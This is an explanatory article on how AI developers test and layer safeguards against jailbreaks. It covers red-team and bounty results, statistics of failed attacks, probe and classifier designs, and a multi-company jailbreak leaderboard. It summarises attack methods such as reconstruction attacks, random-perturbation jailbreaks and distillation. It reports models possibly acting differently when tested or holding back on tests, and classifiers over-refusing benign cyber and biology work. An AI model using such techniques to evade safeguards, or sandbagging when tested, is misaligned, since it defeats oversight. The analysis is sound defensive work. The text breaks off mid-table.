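In some subjects, only specialists can judge whether an answer is dangerous. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested whether a safeguarded version of Astra refused requests that its experts thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests. SecureBio counted an answer as a refusal if it avoided the substance of the question, even when nothing blocked it. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that answers it did not count as refusals varied substantially in risk, so Astra's remaining 17% does not mean that an attacker would succeed 17% of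 the time.

A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a working attack. It attracts more people, with more unusual ideas, than hiring testers on contract, though bounty participants usually have less access to the system. Anthropic included a live bounty for prompt injection in its testing of Sonnet 5, as it had for Claude Opus 4.8. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions and turns the attacks they produce into benchmarks. OpenAI had Gray Swan run 1,810 of these attacks against Astra. If a bounty produces few reports, the system may be strong, or the prize may have been too small to attract skilled attackers.

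### Government testers

UK AISI, which has no product to sell, found the universal jailbreaks described earlier when it attacked GPT-5.6. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

A government tester still depends on the developer for access and time. In its published work on Astra, UK AISI studied, among other things, whether a human or a program could supervise the model by reading its reasoning. It had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model works alone on long tasks. The interface often failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether it would succeed.

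UK AISI also tests different things from one release to the next. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the institute's results from testing the safeguards, but OpenAI and private organisations did the jailbreak testing reported in the GPT-6.2 Astra card. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that UK AISI assessed how capable GPT-6.2 was at cyberattacks. "Tested by UK AISI" can therefore mean that government experts tried to break the safeguards, or that they measured something else, such as the model's capabilities.

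### Why developers test with the safeguards on and off

A test of the whole product comes closest to what a customer could do. Developers also switch safeguards off, for two different reasons.

The first purpose of these tests is to find out how dangerous the model would be if every safeguard failed. Refusals make this hard to measure, because a model may decline to answer a question it could have answered correctly. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about the practical know-how involved in creating biological threats, on which a score of 80% would suggest a high level of risk. Astra scored 63%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. To avoid this guesswork, developers also train "helpful-only" versions, which have no inclination to refuse, and OpenAI gave SecureBio one of these.

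The second reason is to see how much each layer contributes. If the product blocks every attack in a test, the classifier may have caught them all, while the model would have answered every one. In that case, a single new way past the classifier would leave the product unprotected. OpenAI's model-only robustness scores for Astra show how much protection would remain if the classifiers failed.

Testers can find out how much gets past a model and a classifier together only by attacking both at once. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cyber prompts. If a classifier catches nine in ten attacks overall, multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.85% getting through. That calculation assumes that attacks that fool the model are no better than others at fooling the classifier, but an attacker will look for attacks that fool both.

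Results also depend on which product testers use. Of the tasks that involved building a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI notes that the ExploitBench results it published before the launch came from Daybreak Blue access, which was a sensible choice for a test of capability. But those results are a badly misleading guide to what any subscriber could do, as the standard refusal rate is to what someone could do with a stolen Daybreak account.

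Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 has classifiers that detect cyber requests and redirect them to the older Opus 4.8. In cyber tests, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far ahead of both on skills such as exploit development. Neither result is misleading as long as the developer publishes both.

### What system cards leave out

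OpenAI describes the safeguards part of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report, with details that might help attackers removed. That is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or a map of which stage catches what, but it doesn't explain other omissions. OpenAI's account of the four outside firms gives their access and their result, but not how many people took part, how many hours they spent or how many attacks they tried. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether "none found" followed a month of work by a large team or a few days by a small one. Anthropic gave both hours and attempts for its newer classifiers, so publishing such numbers is possible.

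Readers also struggle to compare companies. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's 153-page card for Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5 and found that the companies validated security in fundamentally different ways. OpenAI also warns that scores in its own earlier cards are generally not comparable with those in the newest ones, because its policies, test sets and automated graders keep changing. It therefore runs older models through the current tests, which gives a fair comparison between models but doesn't let anyone check whether the tests themselves got easier.

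The Frontier Model Forum's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks could help settle what counts as a finding, but not how hard anyone looked.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose that testers make n attempts and every one fails. It would be a mistake to conclude that the success rate is zero, but the failures do put a ceiling on it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

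(1 − p)ⁿ

When all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate p is the value at which the chance of seeing no successes drops to 5%. For small p, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of tests with n attempts would produce at least one success.

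| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes this still allows in 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% | 150 |

An impressive-looking run of 5,000 failed attacks in a system card is compatible with anywhere from zero to 6,000 successes in a product that receives ten million attempts. To bring the upper figure below 30, a developer needs a million failed attacks. These must be independent of one another, and most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

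Low success rates also grow quickly when an attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A person could make that many attempts in an afternoon, and a program could make them in minutes unless the provider slows it down or closes the account.

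Gray Swan publishes the probability that a single attempt will break each model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure is 1.4% on requests about chemical weapons. If every request were equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, 50 attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Whether the assumption holds greatly affects how much an attacker gains by retrying. Suppose a test of 100 harmful requests finds an average success rate of 1%. If each request has a 1% chance of getting through on every try, about 63 of them will have got through after 100 tries each. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, retrying gains the attacker nothing. A developer can tell these cases apart by repeating each attack and publishing how the success rate rises with the number of attempts.

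OpenAI's tests of prompt injection show how much the choice of measure can matter. Astra's 99.79% in the company's internal test was a rate per query, so 15 independent queries would give an attacker about a 3% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also had Gray Swan measure the chance of success within 15 attempts directly, using attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who had seen only the first would have expected Astra to do better in the second.

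### Where the bound stops applying

To test dots, the always-on assistants built on Astra, OpenAI had GPT-Red write a malicious email and then revise it based on how the assistant reacted. None of 2,638 attempts succeeded. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at 3 divided by 2,638, or about 0.11%.

But the attempts were not independent. They came in 100 chains of about 26 attempts each, and within a chain GPT-Red kept improving the same email. If a chain started from a bad idea, all 26 attempts may have failed for the same reason, so it is safer to count chains than attempts. Dividing 3 by 100 gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of such chains that would end in a success. That is still useful, but it is a much weaker claim than 0.11%, and OpenAI would have needed more chains, with different starting points, to lower it.

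Attacks on dots existed even though GPT-Red's record of no successes was accurate. OpenAI's human testers, some of whom posed as co-workers, found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI changed the assistants' instructions, which fixed the problems in the situations it retested. It then launched dots while still working on what it called known vulnerabilities. It argued that exploiting them usually took a lot of setup, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and that the attacks were often hard to reproduce.

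The rule of three applies only to more attempts of the same kind as those tested. Attackers after launch adapt to the safeguards, so their attempts may differ from those in the test. One success can also raise the success rate for other attackers. If one attempt in a million finds a reusable jailbreak and the finder posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed until the developer blocks it. The average success rate over the next ten million attempts then depends mainly on how many people copy the jailbreak and how fast the developer reacts. Testers cannot measure either by counting failed attempts before launch, however many there are. In its risk reporting, Anthropic assesses highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks as a separate threat.

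The bound also applies only to the system that was tested. Developers test unfinished versions of a model, then train it further, adjust a classifier or put it inside a new product. Such changes can unintentionally make a model easier to jailbreak, as the early tests of GPT-6.2 showed, so a bound measured before a change may not hold after it. Repeating the whole test after every change would be expensive, so developers repeat part of it and rely on judgement for the rest.

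A newer worry is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. He suspects that the newer model may also have held back on some biology tests, where one group of evaluators found large improvements and others found mixed results, but evaluators can also disagree simply because they use different questions. The concern applies to jailbreak tests too. If a model is more careful when it suspects it is being tested, attacks that fail in testing may succeed after release.

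### Forecasting from thousands of attempts to millions

Nobody can run ten million attacks before every launch, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller tests. The number of successful attacks is a poor basis for extrapolation, because a small test of a fairly safe model may produce none.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each query has some probability of producing a given harmful behaviour, even if the model behaves well in every test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability, and they can measure it without seeing a failure. It is negligible for most queries, and the risk at scale comes from the few with the highest probabilities. They found that the highest probability in a sample of queries grows predictably as the sample gets larger.

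Some invented figures show how this helps. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in 100 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10 million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in a million chance. A tester who ran each of those 10,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the highest probability rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. If that continues, the worst of 10 million queries will have a one in a thousand chance, and people who send it repeatedly will eventually get the dangerous answer.

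Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. A test with 5,000 queries could then support a forecast for 5 million, the limit of the range they checked. More importantly, the forecast assumes that later queries come from the same source as the earlier ones, an assumption that fails when an attacker invents a new technique. The method therefore suits a developer who wants to know what will go wrong as ordinary use grows.

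Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, extrapolated for a deliberate attacker, though a very simple-minded one. Their program made random small changes to a harmful request, such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, and sent version after version until one worked. With 10,000 versions per request it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. The success rate also rose along a regular curve. If S is the share of requests broken after N versions, then roughly

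−log S = aN⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted to the early results. To take invented numbers again, if the program breaks 20% of requests within 100 versions and 50% within 1,000, the curve predicts about 74% within 10,000. A developer could learn this for a tenth of the cost of running the full attack.

The curve is flatter than the one for independent attempts at a fixed success rate, which would reach nearly 100% long before that. Requests differ in difficulty, so the program succeeds on the easy ones early and uses its remaining attempts on the hard ones. Like the method of Jones and colleagues, the curve can forecast results only for a program that keeps making random changes, not for a person who reads the answers and thinks about them. A curve fitted to blind guessing would also be of little use for forecasting an attack such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which learns from each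 verdict.

OpenAI has since used a different forecasting method, based on conversations from real users. For the release of GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details and had the new model write a new final reply to each. An automated grader then checked for replies that broke the rules. OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies, or 5,600 in every 10 million, might violate the policy on harassment before any other safeguard took effect.

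Real conversations are a better guide to everyday use than prompts invented by testers, and OpenAI reports that in earlier research the method could predict whether a problem would become much more common. OpenAI also checked the method against a known answer by having the old model rewrite its own replies and comparing them with the originals. The problem rates differed, sometimes by a significant margin, and OpenAI still calls the method experimental. The conversations also come from people who were using the previous model with the attacks they knew then. The sample therefore leaves out people who were waiting for a more capable model or who start work on a new jailbreak on launch day.

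## The layers of protection in place at launch

Tests before launch cannot find every attack, so developers put several safeguards around a model and count on at least one of them to stop an attack. Engineers call this defence in depth. The Anthropic researchers Perez and Sharma compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still used "defence in depth" as the heading for everything the company does between training and release.

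### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer pastes an online shop's login code into a chatbot and asks it to find the security holes and write a program that exploits the worst one. She works for the shop, but a thief could send the same message. Companies order their safeguards differently and sometimes merge two of them, but a request to a leading hosted model goes roughly as follows.

Before a message is processed, the developer can check which account sent it and whether earlier activity on that account has raised concern. The developer can use this information to decide which version of the model answers and how strict it is. Astra has a second, more cautious refusal setting for users OpenAI has flagged as high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In this setting, the model declines most dual-use cyber requests, meaning those that could serve either defence or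 attack. Account checks do little to stop misuse from a new account with a clean record. OpenAI says it also plans for people who use stolen accounts of trusted users or split a harmful project across several accounts.

An input classifier then checks the message before the model answers. It may block the programmer's request because she asks for a working exploit. Attackers have evaded input classifiers by scattering the words of a forbidden question across a harmless-looking program and telling the model to put them back together. Anthropic calls this a reconstruction attack.

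If the message gets through, the model itself may refuse. It usually understands a conversation better than a small classifier does, so it can point out the holes in the login code and still decline to write the exploit. In OpenAI's tests of refusals in biology, Astra scored 99.8% for safety on the most severe prompts and 97.0% on dual-use ones. It did not refuse 97.8% of harmless prompts, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.9%. Refusal training fails in the ways described earlier, and sometimes persistence is enough to get past it. After a researcher coaxed Fable 5 into continuing despite its refusals, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because the classifiers run separately and keep working when the refusals fail. If so, the classifiers provide most of the protection in the fields where a failure would do the most harm.

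An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. It may catch the answer to a disguised request, because an exploit looks the same however the user asked for it, but it fails when the answer is disguised too.

Some developers send blocked requests to an older, weaker model, as Anthropic does with cyber requests blocked on Fable 5. A legitimate programmer still gets some help, while an attacker gets only the help that the weaker model can give and doesn't refuse. This doesn't protect against attacks that the weaker model can already assist.

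Later, automated systems look for patterns across many conversations. If the programmer's account asks for exploits against twenty unrelated shops, that is much stronger evidence of misuse than any single request. OpenAI may send accounts that pass a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. This kind of review often happens after the model has already helped, and it needs records that some business customers' agreements prevent the developer from keeping. After a review, the developer can ban the account, though the person behind it can try to open another.

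OpenAI hypothesizes that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so blocked responses and account bans along the way would add up to a serious obstacle. This makes it less worried about a single dangerous answer in biology. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where one working exploit may be all the attacker wants.

A developer can also act before the model receives any request. The Frontier Model Forum describes both filtering dangerous material out of the training data and "unlearning", which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. A model can't reveal information it lacks, but the programmer's two requests show the limit of this approach, because finding a security flaw to fix it takes largely the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

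### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's. In January 2025, Perez, Sharma and colleagues published a method for training them from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, allowed topics included high-school chemistry, and blocked topics included purifying restricted chemicals.

The team gave the list to a version of Claude without refusal training and had it write thousands of requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Programs then translated and paraphrased these examples or inserted them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

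The system had an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and stopped the answer once the estimate passed a set level. Users could therefore read an answer as it appeared, without waiting for a check of the whole text.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The team estimated from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. No attack got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to, but only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after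 the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. The team then trained a more practical version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of attacks were on the strict prototype, while the 0.38% figure is for its successor, though accounts of this work tend to present the two together. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

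### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

In their paper on the next generation of classifiers, Perez, Sharma and their colleagues first switched to a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but cost 50% more to run.

Checking traffic in two stages reduced the compute needed. A first check that uses little compute covers all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier that uses more. Since a flag at the first stage leads only to a second check, the first can often flag harmless traffic without annoying users.

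In the final version, the low-compute check is a probe. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds little work. For a mid-sized open model, the team calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. During training, the team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

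If the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system flagged and blocked 0.05%. Anthropic estimates the extra computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

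The team compared four designs. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
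| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the last design's rate comes from a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. With one event, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 0.028 per 1,000, which is above the first design's rate. The refusal rate did not fall at every step. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the drop is about a third when measured against the version of the old design used in this comparison.

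Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final design may be better, but failing to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme does not prove that none exists.

### OpenAI's and Google's systems

OpenAI also uses two tiers of checks for Astra, both for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's account, fast classifiers first decide whether a conversation touches one of these subjects. If any of them flags it, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, identifies the answer's threat category and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. The fast classifiers look for a subject, which is easier to recognise than the harmful content Anthropic trained its probe to detect. The harder question of what the user is getting is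 left to the reasoner. But a conversation disguised as one about cooking may never reach the reasoner.

Some of OpenAI's fast classifiers read activations, as Anthropic's probe does. In higher-risk uses, they can pause an answer partway through while a separate system checks whether the content is harmful. The answer then resumes or stops. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because activations differ between models.

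Google DeepMind's safety framework commits it to further measures once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the framework's first cyber level as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This indicates roughly when Google would strengthen its protection, but not what the protection would consist of. According to the Forum, most companies' cyber thresholds are variations on two abilities: giving unskilled people significant help with sophisticated attacks, and carrying out an attack from start to finish without a human.

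### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that 100 in every million requests are harmful. Two thresholds might compare as follows, using invented but plausible figures.

| Per million requests | Block above 0.8 | Block above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
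| Harmful requests blocked | 80 | 98 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The stricter threshold stops 18 more harmful requests but refuses 19,000 more harmless ones, over a thousand for each additional harmful request stopped. Many people would accept that tradeoff if the 18 were requests for help with a pathogen, but hardly anyone would if they were requests for phishing emails. A developer also cannot reasonably ban someone for a single block, because only about one in 200 requests blocked at the stricter threshold is harmful.

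Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also stops weak jailbreaks. Suppose a plain request for ransomware scores 0.95 and a disguise lowers the score to 0.65. The disguised request would get past a blocking threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.3. At the lower threshold, a disguise that reduces scores by 0.3 would mainly help requests that originally scored between 0.3 and 0.6, most of which are harmless.

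Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. When Anthropic's team had one classifier read both sides of the conversation, serious vulnerabilities and refusals each fell by about half. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra looks more like a trade-off. In SecureBio's tests, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

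### What Fable 5 blocks

Anthropic trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers on four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good actors |
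| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow all of it, with some blocks by mistake |

The online shop programmer's request to find ordinary holes in her login code is low-risk dual use, while her request to write the exploit is high-risk dual use. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of what it prohibits outright, such as testing whether an attack would get past antivirus software. It blocks these uses because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do.

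The line between high and low risk depends on what rival models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that several widely available models can also find, so that somebody repairs them, but wants requests blocked if only Fable 5 could find the flaw. The aim is sensible but difficult to apply, because the classifier often has to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone knows what the flaw is, and the right answer can change whenever a competitor releases a model.

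The safeguards infuriate some defenders. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer techtipsy describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to a product he works on. Claude Code found a flaw that could be fixed by changing one line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic lists repairing a simple flaw as benign, so this looks like a false refusal. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that restrictive models slow down teams responding to an attack in progress. Anthropic lists that response work as benign too. Both complaints are therefore about errors that Anthropic expected when it widened its safety margin, and outsiders can't count how many there are.

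Anthropic's initial rule for biology was even blunter. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone developing a weapon. Anthropic gives captopril as an example of honest work that looks dangerous. Scientists developed this drug for high blood pressure by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

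In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, about 85% less often. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, but dual-use requests still went to Opus 5. Anthropic did not report how often the new classifier missed harmful or dual-use research, only that it would still generally trigger on it.

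### Versions for vetted users

A developer can give users access to more of a model's capabilities if it knows who they are. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI has separate programmes for security researchers and life-science organisations, but keeps monitoring and the most serious blocks in place for both.

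Daybreak Blue allows more than the exploit-building described earlier. Under it, Astra completed 76.9% of tasks that involved attacking a system to test its defences, compared with 7.4% under standard access, and every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. In a separate test of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% with Daybreak Blue, so the programme leaves some safeguards in place.

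Vetting burdens the people it is meant to help. techtipsy objects that Anthropic's cyber programme requires a passport or identity card, takes several business days and makes applicants give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He adds that criminals skip all this and use freely downloadable models with the refusals removed. He is right that safeguards on Fable 5 do nothing to stop those criminals. But the safeguards can still withhold whatever Fable 5 does better than the free models, which is all that Anthropic's high-risk category for finding flaws is meant to protect.

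### When layers multiply protection

Two layers of protection, such as Astra's refusals and a classifier, that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first layer misses 100, and the second misses 10 of those. If both layers have the same weaknesses, the second misses the same 100 and adds no protection.

Most pairs of layers fall somewhere in between. If each layer misses a share p of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

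p² + ρ p(1 − p)

When p is 10%, this gives 1% for ρ = 0, 3.7% for ρ = 0.3, and 10% for ρ = 1. Even with a modest correlation, several times as many attacks get through as simple multiplication would predict.

Developers therefore try to build layers that miss different attacks, which is why OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals and classifiers separately. Perez and Sharma report that, on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Pairing the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers, and used less compute. Two classifiers that read the same text after similar training presumably miss similar attacks, while the probe uses information that neither has.

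That measurement used a fixed list of old attacks, and the correlation may be much higher among attacks that someone has adapted to beat both layers.

Independent layers also protect less than they seem to if the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt. Suppose that one attempt in 100 gets past each of two independent layers. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 10,000 tries on average to beat both. An attacker who can see which layer stopped it may find a trick for the first layer in about 100 tries, keep it, and find one for the second in about 100 more, for a total of about 200, provided the two tricks work together. Fable 5 notifies users when a classifier has blocked a request, which is considerate towards honest users but also lets an attacker know that the classifier, rather than the model, stopped the attempt.

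Some failures remove several layers at once. Someone who steals a vetted defender's account gets a more permissive model and looser classifiers, and the account's past behaviour looks respectable. Someone can also train another model on the protected system's answers, a practice known as distillation. The copy can pick up the original's skills without any of its safeguards, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that even harmless answers about coding may teach skills that are useful for attacks.

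OpenAI has concentrated on protecting the model's private reasoning, which is especially valuable as training material. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered it in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. The model's ordinary answers are harder to protect because the product is meant to give them to customers.

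## How much protection differs between developers and for published weights

On paper, many developers protect their models in similar ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks, more than double the number before that year. According to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* in The Indian Express, the leading companies build their guardrails with the same basic techniques. It is harder to find out how well those guardrails work because, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes, there is no agreed way to compare them.

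In July 2026, FAR.AI published results from running the same attacks against leading models from four companies. Two models withstood every attack, and the other two failed against hundreds.

### The same 1,500 attacks on four models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They rarely copied a public prompt word for word, because developers tend to patch those. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, for example inside a document with gaps for the model to fill. The rest support the attack by giving the model a persona, disguising the text or asking a follow-up question. The techniques can be combined in over 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 combinations that a program picked at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put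 together.

The team tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half had an obviously harmful purpose. The other half, which outside specialists reviewed, were technical requests with little or no legitimate use. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a field. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per field, then on 24, and ran all 72 only if it had worked on at least half each time.

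Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content the team expected. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, they counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the totals below are more likely too low than too high.

Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal in at least one field against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the same measure, 385 of the red-teamer's 500 combinations were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Someone with experience could therefore expect about three out of four attempts at a universal jailbreak to work on Grok. The team found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

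Grok sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When the team sent each of the 180 technical requests ten times without disguise, Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, including seven of the 36 about radiological and nuclear threats. Gemini and Sol each gave harmful answers to one request, and Fable 5 to none.

### What the prices mean

FAR.AI's headline prices for a universal jailbreak are $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Each is an average, calculated by dividing what the team spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The whole search on Grok cost about $3,700. The $58 is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field. None was universal against Grok in biology, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack as drawing out harmful information in every field. It also gives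 a price of $24 for Grok in cyber alone.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 variations on one idea are less useful than 63 different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works reliably:

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (1/u) × r

Here c is the average price of a query. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, and a share s of the combinations do well enough to get a full test of 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. A share u of combinations are universal, so the attacker tries 1/u combinations on average to find one. The last factor, r, is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become more alike.

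Suppose a query costs five cents, a tenth of combinations pass the first check, one in 50 is universal and r is 1.5. Each combination then takes 17.5 queries on average, or about 88 cents. Fifty of them cost about $44, and multiplying by r to correct for similar attacks raises this to $66.

If the team finds no universal jailbreak, u is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the team uses the rule of three instead. After 1,500 failures, up to about 0.2% of combinations could still be universal. At that rate, an attacker would have to try 500 combinations on average, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost $14,200. They report this figure as a lower bound.

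The bound is the same $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol in every field, and for Grok in biology. It reflects how long the team searched, so it doesn't show which of these defences is strongest. It also applies only on average, so a lucky attacker could spend less. It holds only for attackers who draw from the same pool of attacks, and UK AISI had already found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 by other methods.

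FAR.AI bases its claim of a more than hundredfold gap on a comparison of the $58 average with the bound of $14,200. If Grok's estimates are also calculated with the formula, the gap is at least 70 to 140 times, depending on the field, so the claim roughly holds. Grok's weakest field depends on the method. Cyber is the cheapest to break by average spending, but by the formula it is the most expensive of the four fields the team could break. The ranking of the companies is more reliable than any of the prices because it stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

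### Every company protected biology

The team also recorded the share of plain harmful requests that each company's system rejected before the model began to answer. The table shows this share, averaged over the two kinds of request, next to the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak.

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
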